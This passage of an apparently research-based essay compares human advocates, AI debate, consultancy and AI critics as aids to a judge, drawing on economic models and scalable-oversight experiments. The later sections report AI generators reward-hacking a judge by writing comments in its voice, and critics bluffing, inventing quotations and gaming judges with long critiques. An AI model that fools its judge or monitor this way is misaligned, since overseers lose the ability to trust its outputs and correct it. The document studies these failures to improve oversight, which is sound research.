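In the basic model, each advocate looks only for evidence that helps her, so she has nothing to hide. But an advocate who reads a medical record, for example, will find facts on both sides. *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) shows that requiring her to disclose everything she finds can leave the judge with less evidence, because she has less reason to search. Suppose a judge sees a 50 per cent chance that a budget is too low, and an advocate wants to raise that figure. A search would move it to 90 or 10 per cent with equal probability. If she must report either result, she expects the figure to stay at 50 per cent on average, so she has no reason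 to search. If she can hide the bad result, she can gain from searching. The judge will also treat her silence with suspicion, which limits how much she hides.

An opponent doesn't necessarily make an advocate search more. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, found that when experts can hide what they find, each searches less as the others search more, even if they are on opposite sides. An expert who skips a search may miss helpful evidence she could have shown the judge, but the other experts' evidence tends to move the judge towards the truth anyway, so the expert loses less by skipping it. In their analysis, a judge may prefer one biased expert to several, even when some of the others are biased the opposite way.

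Presenting evidence also costs money, since lawyers must sort documents and experts must write reports. Winand Emons and Claude Fluet modelled such costs in 2019 for two opponents who see the same evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, let the two sides see different evidence, and found that adding an opponent can leave the judge worse off. In an invented example, an advocate's silence leaves the judge 40 per cent confident in her client's case, and her evidence would raise this to 50. Reporting it is worth the expense to her only if it adds more than 8 points, so she reports it if she is alone. If an opponent is also gathering evidence, she expects his evidence to correct part of the judge's error, because she knows from her own evidence that 40 is too low. If she expects the correction to bring the judge to 44 on average, her report would add only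 6 points, so she keeps her evidence to herself.

The effect reverses when hiding evidence costs more than showing it. In 2015, for example, US regulators fined Honda $70 million for not reporting hundreds of claims about deaths and injuries. Someone who hides bad news gives the judge too good an impression, which an opponent's evidence will probably correct. Under these conditions, each side's disclosures encourage the other's, and the judge always gains from an extra party. An advocate for people facing benefit cuts should therefore do more good if the agency also faces a penalty for withholding its scoring rules.

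### What a judge can learn from silence

In 1998, the economist Hyun Song Shin gave a different argument for opposing parties. He showed that they can serve a judge better than an arbitrator's own investigation can, even if the arbitrator is as well informed as they are on average. *Decision Rules and Information Provision* (Iossa and Palumbo, 2002) summarises the reason, which is that the judge can place the burden of proof on the better-informed party and so learn something when neither side produces evidence.

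Suppose half of all disputed budget cuts are wrong. The agency can prove the truth in 80 per cent of cases and the family in 40 per cent, and each keeps quiet when the truth would hurt its case. If neither proves anything, the judge should rule for the family, because an agency with a good case would usually have proved it. She is then wrong only when the cut was right but the agency couldn't prove it, which happens in 10 per cent of all cases. An arbitrator who looks for the truth herself and finds it 60 per cent of the time, the average of the two parties, learns nothing about who is right when she fails to find it. She has to guess in the other 40 per cent of cases and gets half of those wrong, which is 20 per cent of all cases.

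Those figures hold only if the burden of proof is on the right party. If the judge rules for the agency whenever neither side proves its case, she errs in 30 per cent of cases and does worse than the arbitrator. By this measure, Bessey's hearing, as Legal Aid describes it, put the burden on the wrong party.

An equally informed arbitrator is also a weak alternative to compare with advocates. An honest investigator with access to everything both parties could find would miss the truth in only 12 per cent of these cases and would guess correctly in half of those, leaving an error rate of 6 per cent. Iossa and Palumbo similarly give the investigator as many chances to find evidence as the two parties have between them, and conclude that the impartial investigator is better if nobody can appeal.

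When parties can appeal, Iossa and Palumbo find a case for letting them supply the evidence if the decision maker has wide discretion and may be biased. Each party knows that its opponent will hide damaging facts, so it has more reason to challenge a bad ruling and search again. This fits disputes like Bessey's, in which the agency decided the appeal itself. If fixed rules limit the decision maker, the parties have less need to monitor it, and an impartial investigator becomes more attractive.

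### Questioning the other side's evidence

Advocates can also challenge the evidence the other side presents. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) model a plaintiff who has the burden of proof. In their worked example, half of cases have only one piece of evidence, which points the right way 70 per cent of the time. The other half also have a second piece, which settles the matter. A plaintiff who finds both may show only the first, and the defendant's lawyer questions her to suggest that she is hiding something. The table gives their results with no questioning, with cross-examination alone, and with re-examination, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer asks further questions to repair the damage.

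| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest plaintiff fails questioning | Deceitful plaintiff fails questioning | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 86% | 50% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| Cross- and re-examination | 84% | 41% | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |

A judge with no evidence would be right half the time, and one who saw all the evidence would be right 85 per cent of the time. Cross-examination alone makes verdicts worse. A lawyer whom nobody will answer chooses questions that the plaintiff will fail as often as possible, while keeping each failure just convincing enough to persuade the judge. Honest plaintiffs often fail too, so wrong verdicts for the defendant replace wrong verdicts for the plaintiff, and the total does not fall. Both sides then search less for evidence, because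 the defendant can rely on questioning instead and the plaintiff is less likely to win with whatever she finds.

Re-examination rescues most of the honest plaintiffs, but the gain over no questioning is only 0.6 points. With a different set of possible questions, whose answers more often look like concealment, even the full procedure does slightly worse than no questioning, at 76.0 per cent. Fluet and Lanzi also show that a neutral examiner who could ask the same questions would get the same information as the two lawyers together. A judge who can ask good questions herself may therefore not need advocates for this task.

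### When only one side has an advocate

When the affected person has an advocate and nobody is assigned to defend the AI decision, the operator's explanation may make the case for the decision. If it sets out the evidence, the advocate is like the second searcher in Beniers and colleagues' sequential scheme. She knows what she has to answer, and a fee of K/x for overturning the decision pays for her search. But the explanation must contain reasons that she and the judge can test, and the notice to Bessey contained little that an advocate could answer.

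Without a usable explanation, the judge hears only one side. If x is 0.3, the advocate finds real evidence against the decision in 30 per cent of cases. In 30 per cent of those, or 9 per cent of all cases, a search on the other side would have found evidence that cancels the advocate's. A judge who accepts the advocate's evidence at face value will wrongly overturn all of these decisions. A careful judge would allow for the evidence she hasn't heard, but Brenner and colleagues' results suggest that people don't allow for it enough.

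The judge can avoid this without keeping a second advocate on every case. Beniers and colleagues note that when the only options are the status quo and a change, a decision maker who leans towards the status quo should ask for the case for change first. She can then commission a defence only if the first advocate finds something. The expected cost of searching is K + 0.3K, or 1.3K, compared with 2K for two full searches, and she never overturns a decision before someone has looked for evidence in its favour.

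In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) found that a lone adviser whose opinion is further from the judge's has more reason to gather information but reveals less of what she gathers. Someone choosing a single advocate might therefore want one who doubts the decision but does not reject it outright.

### Lawyers, officials and AI models

Dewatripont and Tirole's model fits a lawyer who gets paid only if her client wins. It doesn't fit a salaried legal-aid lawyer well, because her effort has to come from professional duty or sympathy for the client. Both lawyers can choose which facts to present, so the models of hidden evidence describe them better than the original model.

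In the basic model, a salaried official never searches, because she earns the same whatever she decides. Many real officials do search, so the model is more useful as a warning about how managers assess them. If managers look only at results, an official who checks both sides carefully and often changes nothing will get no credit for that work. An agency can reduce this problem by having her record every answer she checked and what she compared it with, provided that her managers want her to find errors.

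An AI model searches by computing, so its developer can set how much searching it does and log the steps. This makes unseen effort a weaker reason to use advocates. The problem can return in training if the developer rewards a reviewing model only when it changes the judge's verdict, because finding evidence on both sides is then rewarded no more than finding none. The assumption that searchers cannot forge evidence fits AI models worst. A model can write a plausible but false objection with almost no computation, and a judge who cannot tell it from a sound one may end up rewarding the model for making things up instead of for searching.

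## AI systems arguing before a judge: debate against a single advocate

One way to deal with a model that makes things up is to give it an opponent. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed adding a second model of equal ability, which wins by exposing the first one's errors. They wanted to train models on questions that people cannot judge unaided, and the paper introduced debate as an oversight method.

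### How a debate works

Both models see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge decides which model gave the most true, useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, and training reinforces whatever wins. After training, a model can answer questions without an opponent.

In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge follows a single line of argument, in which each debater attacks the other's last point, instead of hearing a full list of each place's merits. A debater who changes her answer loses,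 so Alice can't switch from Alaska to Hawaii.

Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a false answer has a weak point that its defender can't protect, and a debater does best by starting with the truth. Irving and colleagues say that testing is needed to find out whether this holds for a given judge and kind of question.

It does hold in some mathematical cases. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a billion, which is far too many for the judge to count. Alice also has to state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 30 splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test herself.

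Complexity theory describes which problems a judge can decide with the help of debaters if her computing time grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single advocate makes one statement and nobody replies, she can decide problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. In a debate, Alice speaks first, and she can force a win if she has an opening statement such that for every reply she has an answer, and so on, until the judge rules for her. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Adding an opponent therefore greatly extends what the judge can decide, but the result assumes perfect play and a judge who never misapplies her own rule.

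Irving and colleagues ran only one small experiment, in which two programs argued over an image of a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. When six pixels were revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The programs could not misreport a pixel, and Irving and colleagues warn that debate fails if debaters can lie about the evidence they reveal.

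Bob also needs to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, and the 2018 theorem allows him unlimited computation to find out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which an honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the opponent uses exponentially many.

A harder problem is the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime because it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, so he can't say which half of her argument is false. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* to address this problem. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into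 smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of picking out the false one. The prover must then argue that a particular probability is too high or too low. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps and the estimator gives each a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance, and a prover that can't locate the flaw will struggle to show that any single estimate is wrong. The method's guarantee holds only if tiny changes in these probabilities don't affect the conclusion, so a sound argument that needs all 1,000 steps may not qualify.

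### When the judge cannot see the text

The first successful experiments gave debaters a text and hid it from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people judged questions about a story that they could see only in quotations. They were right 84 per cent of the time after debates between two people, and 74 per cent of the time when one human consultant argued for a single answer, which was wrong in half the cases. Debate brought no such gain when AI systems did the arguing, partly because they quoted less useful evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a gain with AI debaters. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became stronger.

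Debate helped less when the judge could see everything. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues, on nine tasks with AI judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout. But where no text was hidden, a judge weaker than the debaters did only slightly better with a debate than alone, or no better at all. Where there was a hidden text, judges did best when they read it themselves. Much of debate's benefit therefore came from passing on information, and an agency that can show the judge its file can do that more simply.

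Kenton and colleagues also found that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. In a single round the debaters speak simultaneously, so neither can answer the other. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore seems to have come from the judge hearing a case for each answer rather than from rebuttal, so these experiments are weak evidence that lies are easy to refute.

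### Human judges on unfamiliar subjects

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people who knew little about the subjects they judged. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about developments such as nuclear fusion and 3D bioprinting. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it funded research into them and gave up. In debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements over three rounds. In consultancy, one copy defended an assigned statement, true or false, and answered the participant's questions. People made 507 judgements across five experiments, and the table shows the three experiments in which they judged alone. In the last row, people watched a debate and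 then answered a different question about the same subject.

| What people saw | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 | 18 | 57 → 73 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 | 11 | 53 → 57 |

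Only the improvement in the first row is statistically significant. Debate corrected almost five people for each one it misled, which is good evidence that it moves people towards the truth. The evidence that debate makes them reliable is much weaker, because 53 right answers out of 92 could easily come from guessing. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. People who began with a false general belief about the subject went from 20 to 44 per cent correct, a large gain, but most of them were still wrong.

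People who were confident after a debate were more likely to be right. In a pool that included people from the group experiments, 61 per cent were right after the debate, compared with 74 per cent of those who were at least 75 per cent confident. An institution could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else, although the confident ones would be a minority.

### AI judges

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from models that Carro and colleagues had not assigned a belief.

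| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2 | 58.6 |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall are statistically significant. The order of the arguments explains much of the small models' poor results. Gemma usually chose the side argued first, so it was correct 68 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, but only 27 per cent of the time when it came second.

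Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew most of these facts already. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied debate as a source of training rewards in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

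In another test, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, to hold either a true or a false general belief about each subject. After a debate, accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent among judges with the false belief and rose from 91 to 93 per cent among those with the true belief. After hearing a single consultant, accuracy rose from 11 to 21 per cent with the false belief and fell from 92 to 75 per cent with the true one. The judge seems to have deferred to a lone speaker but used the debate to defend what it already believed, much as Carlson and Russo's students interpreted new evidence as favouring the verdict they already leaned towards. However, the researchers had told the model both to stay in character and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, so some of this may be obedience rather than persuasion.

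### More than one judge

Carro and colleagues also sorted people who had watched the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. Majority votes were right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it, the best result for human judges. These results are promising, but they come from a reanalysis rather than a separate test, because the researchers formed the groups after collecting the data.

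The debate has to come before the vote because adding judges magnifies their existing tendency to be right or wrong. If three independent judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. If each is right 45 per cent of the time, their majority is right only about 43 per cent of the time.

Discussion among the judges did not reliably improve their accuracy. People who discussed the debate in small groups went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent correct, while their confidence rose. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49 to 44 per cent when they had to reach a consensus. Members in the minority changed their answers far more often than those in the majority, whether or not the majority was right. Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models improved through discussion, from 58 to 64 per cent. These judges also had different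 invented backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from mixing models. Still, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they are poor checks on each other.

### What a lone advocate does to a judge

A judge can do worse after hearing a single advocate than after hearing none. In Carro and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell significantly, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent, after it heard a single advocate. Kenton and colleagues found that an AI judge did significantly worse on questions involving images with a single advocate than alone. Human judges in the Carro study lost little or no accuracy, but their confidence rose by 16 points. In Brenner and colleagues' experiment, people who had read only one side's arguments were also overconfident.

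Hearing from a single advocate can reduce accuracy mainly among people who were right to begin with. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, left it about the same, at 61.4 per cent before and 60.0 after. But among people with mainstream views, who started out more accurate, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent. When the consultant contradicted their first answer, their accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent.

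Modest deference is enough to produce such losses. Suppose a judge working alone is right 84 per cent of the time, but adopts the consultant's answer in a fifth of cases. If the consultant is wrong half the time, the judge's accuracy falls to about 77 per cent, which is roughly Claude Sonnet 4's result.

### Letting the model choose its side

That calculation also shows a weakness in the comparison. Experimenters made the consultant argue for a false answer half the time, but an organisation would be unlikely to deploy a model that did this. A judge who simply trusted a consultant that was right more often would do better.

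Fabien Roger proposed *open consultancy* in 2024 to make the comparison fairer. The model chooses which answer to defend and is trained to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested a version in which the model chose its answer but had no such training. It chose correctly on 88 per cent of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84 per cent of text questions with nothing hidden and 71 per cent of questions with images. They also tested *open debate*, in which one model chooses its answer and another has to oppose it.

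Open consultancy was more accurate than open debate on questions with a hidden text, and as accurate or more so on other questions, depending on the judge. In open consultancy, however, the judge was about as likely to believe the model when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where the model had an opponent, the judge rejected many more of its wrong answers but also somewhat more of its right ones.

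In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 840 right. A judge who hears only this model accepts 90 per cent of its right answers and 90 per cent of its wrong ones. If she also hears an opponent, she accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 50 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Misses | Right answers rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 144 | 84 | 228 |
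| Open debate | 80 | 168 | 248 |

Debate makes more errors in total here, and would make fewer only if the model were right less than 80 per cent of the time. But debate is still the better choice when misses matter most, as they often do in training, where every accepted wrong answer reinforces the behaviour that produced it.

No one seems to have settled the question for human judges. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, knew of no published test in which any oversight method beat open consultancy when the judges were human and the consultant was a leading model. Carro and colleagues assigned their consultant's side, so their result isn't a comparison with open consultancy.

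Assigning sides may also make false answers too easy to reject. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an earlier paper by several members of the same team, found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. Michael and colleagues noticed that their AI consultants were much worse than people at defending wrong answers. Developers also train most commercial models to be honest. A model that sincerely believes something false, or that training has made good at deceiving graders, would be a harder test of both consultancy and debate.

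### Remedies when only one side speaks

The simplest remedy is to show the judge an argument for each answer. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could question a language model, which they knew was usually right and which answered three of the four questions correctly. Half first read short arguments, written by a model, for both possible answers.

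People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. The odds they gave it roughly tripled, while the other group's rose about fivefold. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall accuracy was 73 per cent with the arguments and 69 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Always accepting the model's answer would have scored 75 per cent. Arnesen, Rein and Michael had tested a similar arrangement in 2024, with a separate consultant for each answer, and found it the strongest alternative to debate among those they tried.

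In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, giving people time and a checklist did not help. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to research 48 questions each, for about 20 minutes a question, after reading an AI model's answer. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Those with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent for the rest. Both groups grew more confident in the model's answer as they researched, even when it was wrong. Ten other people who worked without AI also averaged 73 per cent. That group was small, but these results show no sign that advice from a single AI model made people more accurate.

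Recchia and colleagues add that a judge who knows or can guess what the model would say may lean towards that answer before anyone argues. In an appeal, the reviewer usually does know what the system decided. An agency could withhold the decision until the reviewer has formed her own first view, but not if the person's complaint is about the decision itself.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that anyone who questions a single model about its own answer is the judge in a consultancy. They propose ignoring how convincing the model sounds and counting only checks that have a known chance of exposing an error. For example, someone reviewing a conference schedule can pick requirements at random and compare them with the records. A schedule that breaks a quarter of its requirements has only a 4 per cent chance of passing 11 random checks, but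 one that breaks one in a hundred passes all 11 about 90 per cent of the time. The reviewer's own errors also matter, because she rejects the schedule if a single check fails. If she wrongly fails 2 per cent of the requirements that are met, she will reject a perfect schedule about a fifth of the time.

### Debaters for answers and debaters for people

In all of these experiments, debaters defended answers rather than people. If the question were which funding tier fits Nicholas Bessey, one model would argue for the higher tier and another for the lower, and neither would represent him. If the assessment had overstated his needs, the model arguing for the lower tier would have an incentive to point that out. Experimenters also have models defend true and false answers equally often, so errors in both directions get the same attention.

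A model assigned to Bessey would argue for the higher tier whether or not the evidence supported it. In Irving and colleagues' original debate game, debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one, so telling the truth can be the best strategy for both. A model acting as an advocate cannot switch to the true answer if that would cost its client money. If training rewards the model whenever its client wins, it will reward winning arguments whether they are true or false.

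In a single case, this might not matter to the judge, who would hear much the same two arguments as before as long as an equally capable model defended the lower tier using the same file. If nobody defended it, the debate would become a consultancy, and the consultant's side would depend on the client's interests rather than the consultant's own view of the answer.

Bessey's interests also extend beyond the question of which tier is correct. His advocate might win by attacking the misleading notice, or might accept a settlement, without the judge ever having to decide that question.

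The debate experiments also gave both sides the same model and the same material, but Bessey's family had to argue about a formula they had never seen. A more eloquent advocate would not have gotten them access to it.

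## An AI critic told to attack or told to be fair

An AI critic has no client, so researchers can change which side it is on by rewriting its prompt or its training reward. This makes critics the closest AI test for comparing neutral reviewers with advocates. A fair critic may tell the judge that an answer is right or wrong, but an attacking critic succeeds only if the judge rejects the answer, so it has no incentive to admit that the answer is sound. Debates with assigned sides always include an attacker, so they can't show whether a fair critic would have served the judge better.

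### Training against an opponent

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. A model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on competition mathematics. It acted both as the generator, which wrote a solution, and as the critic, which read a solution and wrote a short critique. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the final answer was right. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the test problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

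The researchers sampled eight verdicts on each solution. The generator's reward, *r*, was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was 1 − *r*. If six of the eight verdicts accepted the solution, the generator earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that rewarded the generator for matching them.

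| Source of the generator's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. That is only two percentage points, but the critic's effect after accuracy peaked matters more. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, so she needs a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment.

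The judge also stayed reliable for longer. Kenton and colleagues measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the wrong ones. Its coefficient is about 0.69. If the generator then learns to trick the judge into accepting 27 of the 30 wrong solutions, the acceptance rate rises from 69 to 90 per cent, but the coefficient falls to zero because the judge accepts right and wrong solutions equally often.

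Without a critic, the generator began to use crude tricks, writing comments in the voice of the judge or of an absent critic called Bob. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training. One problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the remaining letters after lunch. The generator answered 128, because it assumed that the ninth letter always arrives before the afternoon's typing begins. The right answer is 704, since the secretary may have typed that letter already or may receive it at any point in the afternoon. The solution included the remarks "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win", and the judge accepted it.

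Two simpler remedies made matters worse. When the judge picked the better of two solutions, the generator learned to hack the judge faster. When the generator had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell further.

Slower training may explain part of the critic's benefit. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. The generator therefore had less opportunity to learn tricks by any given step. A run without a critic at the same reduced rate would show how much this matters.

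### The prompt and the reward

In three of the four runs with a critic, the researchers told it it was an "Honest Broker" whose "primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost". It was supposed to confirm correct solutions and report only errors that changed the answer. In the other run, they told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution and never to suggest that the solution was correct, even if it couldn't find a mistake.

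Both prompts led to the same behaviour. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning where it could, and otherwise quibbled about the wording of the problem, for example whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones.

This is unsurprising given the reward. When the critic confirms a correct solution and all eight verdicts accept it, the critic earns nothing, but a quibble that changes one verdict earns it 0.125, so training reinforces quibbling. Like the forensic experts who drifted unasked towards the side they thought had hired them, this critic drifted, even though it was explicitly instructed not to.

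This is good evidence that a prompt can't keep a critic neutral when its reward is partisan. It is weaker evidence about fair critics in general, because every critic in the comparison had the same partisan reward. The finding also rests on one run with the attacking prompt and on a partly automated reading of transcripts. In all four runs, the researchers told the judge that the critic had orders to find flaws even in correct solutions, so the judge expected bias even from a critic told to be fair.

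Training for reward also overrode an instruction to misbehave. The researchers told the generator to hide a mistake in its solution and finish with a wrong answer. It complied at first, though one solution revealed the instruction with the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, it stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. The researchers also told a critic to argue for whichever verdict was wrong, this time with a weakened judge. Training did not stop that critic from inventing errors, presumably because a false objection gets as much reward as a true one if the judge believes it.

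Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model that has only just been told to mislead may stop much more easily than one that learned to over long training.

### Rewarding a critic for the truth

A developer who wants a fair critic could try rewarding fairness. Kenton and colleagues did this in a side experiment with a generator they had stopped training. When they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could evidently recognise wrong solutions but had trouble persuading the judge, whose verdicts may have been too hard to change or too erratic to give the critic a useful signal.

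A larger difficulty is that this reward requires the true answers. A developer who has them can use them to train the generator directly, while one who doesn't can observe only the judge's verdicts, much as Dewatripont and Tirole's employer could pay only for decisions. A critic rewarded when the judge agrees with it would learn to predict the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. The developer could instead train a fair critic on problems with known answers and use it on other problems, but none of these experiments tested whether it would stay fair on them.

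It is also unclear how much the incentive to attack adds beyond a second opinion. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a judge assisted by critics that had not trained alongside the generator did no better than the judge alone. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result in 2026 by imitating training rather than running it. For each of 28 questions, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The group then selected the solutions that did best with a weaker judge and the critiques that did the most damage.

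On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's ratings alone lowered their accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique corrected this, but replacing it with the most damaging critiques made almost no measurable difference. The two results may be compatible, because picking the best of ten or twenty solutions gives a generator far fewer chances than long training does to find what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a sharper critic may matter only under greater pressure. Its sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

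### Critics that exploit the judge

An attacking critic can win by finding a mistake or by fooling the judge. In early runs with no limit on length, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer critiques, which swayed the judge, and it soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the generator's accuracy collapsed in such runs. The researchers therefore penalised critiques longer than a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless there is some such restriction. But a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

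The judge had to separate valid objections from invalid ones, as two examples show. In one, the generator claimed to have found the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. The critic replied that no three real numbers could produce that value, because at that value the equation they had to satisfy had only one real root. The judge checked this and correctly rejected the solution. In the other, the generator solved a problem about logarithms correctly, but the critic claimed to find a "single, outcome-changing error" in its treatment of a special case. The phrase came from the critic's prompt, which told it to look for such an error. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

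A weaker judge had more trouble. The researchers turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the generator of misreading the question, and wrote in bold and capitals. The judge was still more reliable with this critic than without one. Letting the generator reply raised the weaker judge's accuracy further, nearly to that of the normal judge with a single critique. This resembles the way re-examination helped honest plaintiffs in Fluet and Lanzi's model, although the generator also used capitals and accusations in its replies. With the normal judge, a reply gave no advantage.

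Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to let the critic lie. They compare it to a "highly motivated defense attorney" and explain that the developer keeps only the generator's first answer after training, so the critic's honesty matters only if it affects that answer. They still dislike the bluffing, partly because it requires word limits that may suppress real objections.

That argument doesn't apply to a critic that reviews finished decisions about people. A judge will act on its objections, so a false objection that persuades the judge leads to a wrong reversal. These experiments therefore support using attacking critics in training much more than in an appeals office.

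### A critic free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes closer to the work of an appeals office, because its critic helped a judge assess finished answers and no model received training. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. The same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model from the same developer then judged the solution. The baseline was open consultancy.

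Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages their performance on right answers and on wrong ones, so a judge who approves every answer scores badly. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer itself. The table shows both results.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
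|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

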